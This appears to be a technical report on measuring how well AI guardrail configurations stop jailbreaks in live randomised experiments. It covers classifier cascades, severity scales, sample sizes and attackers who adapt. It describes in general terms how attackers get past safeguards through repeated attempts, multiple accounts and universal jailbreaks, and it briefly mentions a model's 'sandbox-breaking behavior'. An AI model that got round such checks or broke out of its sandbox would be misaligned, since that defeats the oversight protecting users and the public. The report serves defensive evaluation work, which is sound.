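# Measuring guardrail effectiveness in production when attacks are rare and adaptive

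## Guardrails, live experiments and the example used throughout

Companies that offer AI models to the public use guardrails, which are systems that detect, block or flag harmful requests and answers. Developers also train the models to refuse such requests, and guardrails exist largely for the cases where that training fails. Most guardrails are classifiers, smaller AI models that score how likely a text is to be harmful. A configuration is one complete setting of the guardrails: which classifiers run, at what thresholds, and what happens when a score crosses its threshold. Configurations change often. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed the guardrails on its Fable models at least four times between June and November 2026, and each time somebody had to judge whether the new configuration was better.

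Internet companies usually choose between two versions of a product by randomly assigning live users to each and comparing the results. Doing the same with guardrails would mean comparing attacks, which are conversations in which someone tries to obtain help that the guardrails exist to prevent, and above all breaches, the attacks that succeed. But attacks are a tiny share of use, and they come in bursts from a few actors who change what they do when the defence changes. Whether a live experiment can still show which configuration stops more attacks depends on how guardrails work and on the assumptions behind randomised experiments.

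### How a production guardrail works

The simplest design checks the user's request before the model answers it, and the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers worked this way, with one classifier on the input and another on the output. They are named after the "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow, which Anthropic uses to generate their training data. Further testing revealed attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request, then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time with the whole conversation as context.

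This version was harder to get past, but it cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. The production system avoids this expense by working in two stages. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, screens every exchange. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system passes the exchange to a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. It refuses only if the combined score is high. The probe's threshold can therefore be low, since a false alarm at that stage uses only a little extra computation and users don't notice it. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow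 mode, recording verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries.

A classifier produces a score, and a person chooses the cut-off for blocking. A lower cut-off catches more attacks but also causes more false refusals, where the guardrail blocks harmless requests. A claim that one classifier catches more than another means little unless the two block a similar share of ordinary traffic. In much of their testing, Cunningham and colleagues therefore calibrated the classifiers they compared to the same refusal rate, 0.1%, on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

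For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic put the cut-off deliberately far to the cautious side. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which the company restricted to a small group of partners because it finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the resulting "safety margin": the company sets the cybersecurity classifiers to fire on a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A companion post by Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

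| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until the company has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as safety margin |
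| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, applying patches | Allow; any block is probably a false refusal |

The margin is adjustable, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a larger margin, fewer harmful requests fall below the cut-off, and someone who finds a minor way around the classifiers often gets only help that falls inside the margin and is nearly harmless. But the larger margin also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who complained that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post.

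A company can move a classifier's cut-off or train a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests more cleanly, and outsiders can easily confuse the two changes. After researchers at Amazon found a way round the Fable 5 safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but accepted more false refusals in routine coding. In August, it changed its biology classifier to intervene less often. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and that biology-related interventions fell by about 85% in testing. Anthropic also checked that the new version still "generally" fired on harmful material and dual-use research, which leaves room for a small loss of protection that would be hard to detect.

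The configuration also includes what happens after a classifier fires. The simplest response is to refuse the request. With Fable 5, the request instead goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user is notified. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. A milder option is to keep the same model but add instructions to its system prompt, the standing text that governs its behaviour, when a classifier suspects, for example, an attempt to produce spam. Anthropic lists this "response steering" among its enforcement actions.

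Other guardrails work after the answer has gone out. Some attacks consist of many requests that each look unremarkable, and they can be detected only by reviewing the whole series. This was one reason Anthropic required 30-day retention of all Fable 5 traffic at launch, a rule it has since relaxed for some business customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer form of this offline monitoring. After each response, a short added instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation, and its output includes the type of harm and a priority score for human review. On Fable 5 the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is twenty times the total flag rate of the blocking system on Sonnet 4.5. It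 would be intolerable if each flag interrupted a user, but it is workable here because the flags only sort a queue for reviewers. Since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. When reviewers confirm misuse, Anthropic can ban the accounts. A ban can't undo the help already given, but it may end a campaign, which is a group of attacks by the same actor or with the same technique.

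### What a randomised experiment does

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity guardrails, partly because Fable 5.1 may now search for software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.2 followed two months later. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% in early testing and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. Blocks are plentiful and the system logs every one, so their number is easy to establish, but robustness depends on the attacks that get through, which the logs don't identify.

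If a company counts fewer breaches in the month after a configuration change than in the month before, it can't tell from that comparison alone whether the new configuration is better. The group behind most of October's attacks may have lost interest in November, a new model may have attracted different users, or the reviewers may have been busy with other work and found fewer of the breaches that occurred.

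A randomised experiment runs both versions over the same period. The service randomly assigns each user, or each conversation, to one of two groups, called arms, and each arm gets its own configuration. The company then compares the arms on a metric it chose in advance, such as the share of conversations that end in a refusal. The assignment doesn't depend on who the users are or what they want. With enough users, the arms will therefore be alike on average in everything except the configuration, including in ways that nobody recorded. A holiday or a sudden wave of new customers affects both arms. If the metric still differs, either the configuration made the difference or chance put more of the relevant people in one arm.

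To account for chance, statisticians work out how large a gap it tends to produce on its own. Suppose an online shop shows two checkout pages to 10,000 visitors each, and 500 visitors buy something on the old page. Even if the new page were exactly as good, its count would seldom be exactly 500, and gaps of about 30 in either direction would be routine. So 520 purchases on the new page would mean very little, because two identical pages would show a gap of 20 or more in about half of all such experiments. With 600 purchases, the shop could be fairly confident that the new page was better, because identical pages would show a gap of 100 or more only about twice in a thousand experiments. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time.

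A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the two versions are equal, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. An experiment's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, if that difference exists.

### Why a company would want one for guardrails

The alternative is an offline benchmark, a fixed collection of recorded or written attacks that the company runs through both configurations. Benchmarks cost little, the company can repeat them at will, and no real attacker gains anything from them. But they contain only attacks that somebody has already thought of. In Anthropic's own tests, its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that later testing found two broad families of attack to which they remained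 vulnerable. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9 after an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours. By June 12 the US government knew of the Amazon bypass and had imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic described the bypass as minor, but the pre-launch tests had not prevented it.

Anthropic first tested a classifier for nuclear risks on synthetic conversations, where it flagged none of the harmless examples and caught almost 95% of the harmful ones. The company then ran it on a percentage of live Claude traffic and, on that basis, reported that it also worked outside the test environment. Live traffic includes the attackers the company worries about, who have their own motives and persist for as long as the prize seems worth it to them. An experiment on live traffic would compare two configurations against these attackers rather than against a collection of last year's attempts.

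### An invented service

The example used throughout this report is a hypothetical service. Its numbers are round so that they are easy to check, and they are not estimates for Anthropic or any other company. The service handles 10 million conversations a day, split evenly between configuration A and configuration B. The base rate, the share of all conversations that are attacks, is one in 100,000, or 100 attacks a day. The breach rate, the share of attacks that become breaches, is 4% under A and 2% under B.

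| Per day | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Breach rate | 4% | 2% |
| Expected breaches | 2 | 1 |

B is clearly better. The service would suffer four breaches a day with all traffic on A and two with all traffic on B, a difference of 730 a year. However, the company does not know this, and the experiment produces about three breaches a day to learn from. Even if every attack were independent, B's arm would have at least as many breaches as A's on roughly two days in five.

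The same traffic is more than enough to answer other questions. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the rate measured for Constitutional Classifiers++, each arm would record 2,500 flags a day, so the company could tell within a day whether one configuration blocks noticeably more than the other. It would quickly learn how much each configuration annoys its customers, but would need much longer to learn how well each one protects people.

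### Where attacks strain the method

An ordinary experiment relies on having enough events to count. The shop had 500 purchases among 10,000 visitors, while the service has one or two breaches among five million conversations. The precision of the comparison depends on the number of attacks and breaches, so another ten million harmless conversations would not improve it.

The usual formulas also assume that units are independent. In a shop's experiment, for example, knowing whether one visitor buys something doesn't help predict whether the next will. Attacks don't fit this assumption. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes attempts to copy a model's abilities on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts, which would appear in a log as thousands of users. If 40 of the service's 100 attacks on one Monday come from a single campaign using one technique, and the technique works against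 A but not against B, the company has learned one fact about one technique, but a formula that assumes independence would count it as 40 separate pieces of evidence.

Finally, the method assumes that people behave as they would have done without the experiment. Shoppers meet this assumption because they do not know that another checkout page exists, and would hardly care. Attackers may not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test its safeguards, and a visible guardrail gives them something to test against. The company at first kept one set of Fable 5 guardrails invisible for this reason. Willison (2026) quotes its admission, two days after launch, that this was the wrong trade-off and that users should see when a safeguard intervenes. In a live experiment, an attacker with several accounts may find that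 the same request fails on one and succeeds on another, and will stay with the one that works. Attacks then move from B's arm to A's. The gap between the arms therefore depends partly on attackers being able to choose between them, which they can no longer do once the company gives everyone B.

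## What it means for one configuration to be more effective

In the invented service, configuration B counts as better because 2% of attacks succeed under it, against 4% under A. The company could also compare the two on how many conversations they block, how many attacks they catch, or how much harm the successful attackers go on to do. Statisticians call the exact quantity that an experiment should estimate its estimand. The company has to choose the estimand before the experiment starts, because a configuration can be better on one of these measures and worse on another.

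Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that tests of AI safeguards often skip this step. They found a published study of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) that compared success rates measured in different ways, much like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. Its own method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful, while the older method drew a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so much of the gap could have come from the difference in how successes were counted.

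### Six candidates

| Estimand | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks per conversation | Share of all conversations that the guardrail blocks | Whether those conversations were attacks |
| Share of attacks caught | Share of attacks that the guardrail blocks | Whether those attacks would otherwise have succeeded |
| Breach rate | Share of attacks that succeed | How many attacks there are |
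| Breaches per day | Number of attacks per day times the breach rate | How much harm each breach does |
| Severity-weighted harm | Sum of all breaches, each weighted by the harm it does | What attackers do next |
| Harm after adjustment | The same sum once attackers have responded to the configuration | Harm that attackers do elsewhere |

The share of attacks a guardrail catches does not determine the breach rate, because the model would refuse many attacks or give useless answers to them even without a guardrail. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran 800 attack prompts against a small open model, Llama-2-7b-chat, with and without various safeguards. One probe blocked 514 of the prompts, but the pattern of successes and failures was almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965), because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.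 A crude check for unusual text blocked only 295 prompts but changed the outcomes far more (a correlation of 0.520). *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a related problem with harmfulness scores. The thresholds it tested reduced harm overall, but among harmful requests, those that went on to succeed tended to get lower scores.

### Splitting harm into three factors

The measures that count harm fit into one equation:

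expected harm = number of attacks × breach rate × average severity

Average severity here means the average over breaches, since failed attacks do no harm. If every breach does one unit of harm, the total is 100 × 0.04 × 1 = 4 units a day with all traffic on A, and 2 units a day with all traffic on B.

A new configuration can change all three factors. It may discourage attackers, or it may make them retry and so increase the number of attacks. It can also change how bad the remaining breaches are. When Fable 5's classifiers fire, a weaker model answers, so an attacker who still gets something harmful probably gets a less capable version of it. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports a similar effect from training models to give a safe partial answer where they would once have either refused or complied in full. On malicious prompts, fewer answers were graded at the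 highest level of a four-level harm scale and more at the second-lowest, so a count of breaches would have understated the improvement.

Because the factors multiply, a change in one can offset a change in another. If B halves the breach rate but attackers try twice as often, the number of breaches stays the same. It therefore helps to report each factor as well as their product. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, does this for staged requests. It records how often the model fails to comply, then has a judge score each compliant answer on four components, including its completeness and how far it goes beyond public sources. Refusals and empty responses contribute zero to the expected harm.

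### When fewer blocks are good news

When attacks are this rare, the total number of blocks hardly depends on attackers. In the invented service, each arm records 2,500 flags a day and receives 50 attacks, so at least 98% of the flags are on harmless conversations. If every attacker left, flags would fall by at most 2%. If blocks fell by half in the month after a company changed its guardrails, most of the drop would have to come from ordinary traffic, for example because the company had narrowed its safety margin, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

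The company could ask reviewers to count only blocked attacks, but that number is ambiguous too, because it can fall when fewer attacks arrive or when more of them succeed. Suppose the whole service runs configuration A, and the guardrail blocks every attack that doesn't succeed. Of 100 attacks a day, 96 are blocked and four succeed. A month later, reviewers find only 48 blocked attacks a day. Half the attackers may have given up, so that 50 attacks arrive and two succeed. Or all 100 attacks may still arrive, with many using a technique that the guardrail doesn't detect, so that 52 succeed.

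A randomised experiment removes part of this ambiguity. Both arms draw on the same pool of attackers, so if reviewers confirm far fewer blocked attacks in one arm, that arm probably missed some attacks. This inference fails once attackers start to favour one arm.

### When attackers have to try harder

The breach rate depends on what the company counts as an attack. In the invented service, each conversation counts separately, so one person who tries 50 times contributes 50 attacks. If each try has the same independent chance of success, that person has an 87% chance of getting through at least once under A and a 64% chance under B. B halves the success rate per attempt but reduces this person's overall chance of getting through by only about a quarter.

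A hypothetical configuration C takes ten times as much effort to breach as A. Each day, four determined people each attack the service until they succeed. Under A this takes 25 attempts per person on average, which gives 100 attacks and four breaches. Under C it takes 250, which gives 1,000 attacks and still four breaches. The breach rate falls from 4% to 0.4%, but the harm is the same.

C is still useful because real attackers give up. If each attacker stops after 50 attempts, 18% succeed under C, compared with 87% under A. Those who continue also give the company's offline monitoring ten times as many conversations in which to detect them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends plotting the share of goals that attackers achieve against the number of attempts, which would distinguish a configuration that is hard to get past once from one that keeps blocking attackers over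 repeated attempts.

### When breaches are not equally bad

B could also stop more attacks than A but let through more of the most dangerous ones. Suppose five of the service's 100 daily attacks seek help with something far more dangerous than the rest. A stops all five but lets through four ordinary attacks. B lets through one ordinary attack and one dangerous one. The breach rates are still 4% for A and 2% for B, but B does more harm if a dangerous breach is more than three times as harmful as an ordinary one. If it is 50 times as harmful, the daily harm is equivalent to 4 ordinary breaches under A and 51 under B.

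So the company needs a way to decide how much worse one breach is than another. After redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws, and notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners helping to draft it. The scale grades a jailbreak on four axes:

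| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output significantly speeds up expert attackers | Existing tools already do the same, or an expert has to sort good output from bad |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets and tasks | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work | Turning the technique into an attack takes much effort and skill |
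| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The sum of the scores determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its scores on the other axes. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if a narrow technique has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

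Anthropic doesn't say how many times "several" is, so anyone comparing configurations has to choose a number. Which configuration is more effective can depend on that choice and on a handful of severe breaches. Over a year, the service suffers 1,460 breaches with all traffic on A and 730 with all traffic on B. Suppose that all of these are at CJS-1 except for a few of B's, which are at CJS-4. If each level is five times worse than the last, a CJS-4 breach counts as much as 125 CJS-1 breaches, and six CJS-4 breaches are enough to make B the worse configuration. With a factor of three, it takes 29, and with a factor of ten, it takes only one.

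The scale also can't directly replace "average severity" in the equation. It grades techniques, and two of its axes, discoverability and ease of weaponization, largely describe how many people will be able to use the technique. The number of attacks already reflects how many people use it, so multiplying the number of breaches by the full CJS weight would count them twice. Of the scale's axes, capability gain comes closest to measuring the harm of a single breach.

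Even capability gain changes with time, because Anthropic measures it against the tools available on the day of the assessment. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would rate as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A company's severity-weighted harm may therefore fall from one year to the next only because other people's tools have improved.

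People also disagree about individual ratings. When a hacker reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after launch, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but contest the severity of what they report. A shared scale might narrow such disputes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system in November 2026, according to Ferreira (2026), *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. For an experiment, it matters most that the raters don't know which arm each breach came from.

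### When attackers go elsewhere

The idea of measuring harm against the available alternatives also applies to attackers who respond to B by switching to another company's model. These attackers can turn to at least one other model with weak safeguards. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, with success rates of 98–100% in every domain it tested. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked on it without modification.

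Moving the whole service from A to B prevents two breaches a day. If both attackers then get help elsewhere that is half as useful to them, the net reduction in harm equals one breach a day, although the company records two fewer breaches. When the model with the weakest safeguards is also much less capable, attackers lose something by switching to it, so the subtitle of FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", is an overstatement in that case. No experiment on one company's traffic can measure how much they lose, because the remaining harm happens on another company's servers.

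### When a guardrail is too good to measure

A company that has settled on an estimand may still find that its test can't estimate it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's study shows how this happens. They wanted to know whether stacking several safeguards helps, which depends on whether the safeguards fail on different attacks. They found that researchers had been mixing up three estimands:

- **Behaviour-level co-vulnerability:** whether attackers can obtain the same kinds of harmful help past two safeguards when they tailor a separate attack to each.
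- **Prompt-level co-failure:** whether one and the same prompt gets past both.
- **Assembled-stack residual:** how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds, which is what a company that deploys the stack actually faces.

One study tested seven safeguards on two small open models, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each request, an automated search looked for a wording that would get past the safeguard. The study ran every search three times, and also ran it against the undefended model to measure how closely two runs of the same attack agree without a safeguard. On Vicuna-7B, the less resistant model, the undefended runs correlated at 0.62. No two safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above that, a difference well within the noise. Most of the apparent overlap between safeguards came from the requests, some of which are easier to get answered.

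The safeguards together stopped fewer attacks than their separate measurements implied. With the strongest safeguard left out, those measurements implied that 47% of attacks would get past all six others, but 57% did when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together.

They had left out that safeguard, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, because it blocked too many attacks for the method to work. It cut attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, so its results were nearly the same for every request, and a correlation depends on variation. Because the guard blocked almost everything, every pair that included it scored close to zero, which could be mistaken for perfect diversity. On Llama-2 it let through 1% of attacks, and three estimates of how consistently it failed on the same requests were −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. They conclude that their method is "informative where the defenses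 are weak and uninformative where they are strong", and they leave the problem open.

A live experiment has the same difficulty, since better configurations leave fewer breaches to compare. Testing the guardrails around a weaker model would produce more breaches, but the results may not hold for the production model. One of the seven safeguards reduced attack success on Vicuna but not on Llama-2, even though the prompts were identical.

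### The average attack or the worst one

The guard's 3% breach rate also depended on the attack. Against a second kind of automated attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, it let through 19%. A system prompt that primes the model to refuse let through 75% of the first kind, no better than having no safeguard, but only 7% of the second. The system prompt has the lower average breach rate if fewer than about one attack in seven is of the first kind, and otherwise the guard does. Judging each safeguard by the worse of its two results favors the guard, at 19% against 75%.

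Those who favour the average argue that harm comes from attacks that people actually carry out. A weakness that nobody uses does no damage, and closing it may cause many false refusals, as when Anthropic blocked the minor bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a success rate means little without a stated distribution of attackers' goals. They accept that it is useful to prove a weakness exists, but this doesn't show that one system is safer than another. Given enough attempts, almost any configuration will fail at least once, so a worst case without a limit on effort can't separate A from B. Benchmarks can produce averages too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds, and in November 2026 it gave 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.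 But these are averages over attacks that the testers selected, not over the real mix of attacks in live traffic.

Security researchers answer that attackers decide the real mix. Engineers can estimate how often a redundant system will fail because they assume that the demands on it follow a fixed distribution. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an opponent who can see what the safeguards have in common chooses the demands. Last month's average covers only the techniques people used last month. If one attacker finds a jailbreak that always works, it may account for one breach on Monday and hundreds by Friday. In its 2025 plan for safeguards, Anthropic named highly effective universal jailbreaks as the most worrying technique. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, defines a universal jailbreak as one where the same added text gets a model to comply with many different requests.

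Worst-case measures need some limit to be useful, and researchers have found ways to set one. FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks safeguards by the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. Even this version performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold.

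The case for using the average is stronger for harms that add up, such as spam or routine fraud, because a rare success changes the total very little. The worst case is a better guide for help with a biological weapon, where one success may do more harm than everything else in the log. A live experiment can estimate only the average over the attacks that arrive while it runs. If nobody exploits a severe weakness in B during the experiment, that weakness adds nothing to B's count of breaches, no matter how many conversations the company includes.

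## How many attacks an experiment needs

Before the company starts a live experiment, it has to decide how long to run it. The simplest calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every breach (which is hard in practice), that attacks are independent of each other, and that attackers stay in one arm. Even with these generous assumptions, the invented service needs more than three weeks to show that configuration B halves the breach rate.

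### Counting breaches instead of conversations

Suppose the two arms together have produced 30 breaches. The arms have equal traffic, so if the configurations are equally good, each breach was equally likely to occur in either arm, and the number in B's arm behaves like the number of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin. If B halves the breach rate, A's arm has on average two breaches for every one in B's, so each breach has a one-third probability of being in B's arm. In general, if B's breach rate is r times A's, that probability is p = r/(1 + r), and B's count follows a binomial distribution.

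The calculation no longer depends on the number of conversations. The company only needs enough breaches to tell a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 from a fair one. Differences between busy and quiet days don't matter either, because if the event rate rises by the same factor in every arm, the chance that the next event comes from a given arm stays the same. Lindon and Malek (2020) rely on this property in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*.

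Companies commonly plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The usual approximation for the number of breaches is then

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, since a fair coin lands more than 1.96 standard errors from one half in 5% of experiments. The 0.84 raises n enough that four experiments in five pass that threshold when B really is better. If B halves the breach rate, p is 1/3 and n is about 68. (An exact calculation gives about 72, because breaches come in whole numbers.) The expected split is 45 breaches in A's arm and 23 in B's. At three breaches a day, the experiment takes 23 days.

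| B's true effect on the breach rate | Breaches needed | Time in the invented service |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 90% | 9 | 4 days |
| Cuts it by 75% | 19 | 8 days |
| Cuts it by 50% | 68 | 23 days |
| Cuts it by 25% | 382 | 109 days |
| Cuts it by 10% | 2,830 | 2 years |

Small improvements take so long to detect because the required count grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (Liu, Bettaney and Chamberlain, 2018) reports the same pattern for advertising. An advertiser needs 1,352 purchases in the control group to detect a 10% rise in purchases, and 124,459 to detect a 1% rise.

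Severe attacks are rarer still. If one conversation in 10 million seeks the most dangerous kind of help, the service receives one such attack a day. With breach rates of 4% and 2% for the two configurations, a severe breach happens about once every 33 days, so 68 breaches would take a little over six years. Anthropic changes its Fable guardrails often enough that it would have replaced both configurations long before then.

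Published comparisons also rest on small counts. Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack both their older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier that replaced it. The testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one, so the rate per query fell by more than half. But the newer system received only about a quarter of the combined queries, so even if the two were equally robust, it would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four. The final production system had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If it were only as robust as the older system, it would do that well by luck about 15% of the time. The newer designs closed known gaps, which is a good reason to expect them to be more robust, but these counts alone don't establish that they are.

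### When nobody gets through

A very good configuration may have no breaches in an experiment. If the breach rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n attacks without a breach, the upper 95% limit on the breach rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned for 1,250 patients on a painkiller, and calculated that if none had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence.

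B's arm has no breaches on more than one day in three. On such a day, all 50 attacks fail, which puts the upper limit on B's breach rate at 6%, above A's rate of 4%. To show that B's rate is below 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 attacks in a row without a breach, which would take 60 days. Counting conversations instead of attacks doesn't lower the limit. No breaches in five million conversations gives a limit of 0.6 breaches per million conversations, but each million contains only ten attacks, so the limit is still 6% of attacks.

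A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly people looked, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns. Anthropic said in its September 2026 threat report that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. That is encouraging, but nobody can calculate an upper limit on the breach rate from it without knowing the number of attempts.

The rule also assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers by trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, even though the classifiers had not changed.

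### When attacks come in campaigns

The calculation so far treats breaches as independent, but attacks in the same campaign often succeed or fail together. The within-campaign correlation, ρ, measures how strongly their outcomes are related. When ρ is 0, the outcome of one attack gives no information about the others in its campaign, and when ρ is 1, they all succeed or all fail.

The correlation ρ can change during a campaign. One AI lab in the Anthropic report, trying to extract Claude's reasoning, sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then ran a larger attack with the techniques that had worked. The test requests probably had mixed results, so ρ would have been low. It would have been much higher in the larger attack, because the lab had already selected for techniques that worked.

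To see what this does to the sample, suppose each attack's outcome has variance σ². The total for a campaign of m attacks has variance mσ² if the attacks are independent. Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which gives

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the required sample size. With campaigns of 50 attacks and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The service's 100 attacks a day provide about as much information as four independent ones, so the experiment lengthens from 23 days to about 19 months.

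| Attacks per campaign | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 days | 23 days | 23 days |
| 10 | 43 days | 125 days | 227 days |
| 50 | 134 days | 580 days | 3.1 years |

Real campaigns differ in size, so m in the formula should be the campaign size averaged over attacks, not over campaigns. This is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. For the Monday when 40 of the service's 100 attacks came from one campaign, suppose the other 60 came from 60 unconnected people. Then m is 16.6, the design effect at ρ = 0.5 is 8.8, and the experiment takes about 200 days. Using the average of 1.6 attacks per campaign would give a design effect of only 1.3, which is too low because the large campaign dominates the variance.

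Ordinary product tests have a milder version of this problem. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) describes an experiment at Apple that needed four weeks, not the one week given by the standard formula, after accounting for correlation between sessions of the same user. A company that ignores such correlation also gets false alarms. With a design effect of 25.5, the usual standard errors are five times too small, so two identical configurations would appear significantly different well over half the time.

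The largest campaigns in the Anthropic report are attempts to train other models on Claude's answers, known as distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the largest such campaign it has measured. Its figures for four other Chinese companies, over periods between two weeks and three months, are 23 million for Moonshot, 12.1 million for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Zhipu and 0.4 million for Xiaomi. Alibaba's campaign makes up about four fifths of the total. If each campaign succeeded or failed as a whole, these five would provide only about as much evidence as one and a half campaigns of equal size.

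### Randomising actors, not accounts

The service could avoid much of the design effect by randomising individual conversations. Each campaign would then appear in both arms, so differences between campaigns would partly cancel out. The estimate would look more precise, but it would no longer measure what happens when an attacker faces only B.

A person who tries 50 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once under A and a 64% chance under B. If half of this person's conversations go to each configuration, the chance is 78%, which applies to neither configuration. Once the person succeeds in A's arm, they may stop, and B never receives the remaining attempts. Bans cause a similar problem, because if B's flags lead reviewers to ban an account, its attacks disappear from A's arm too, and A looks safer than it is.

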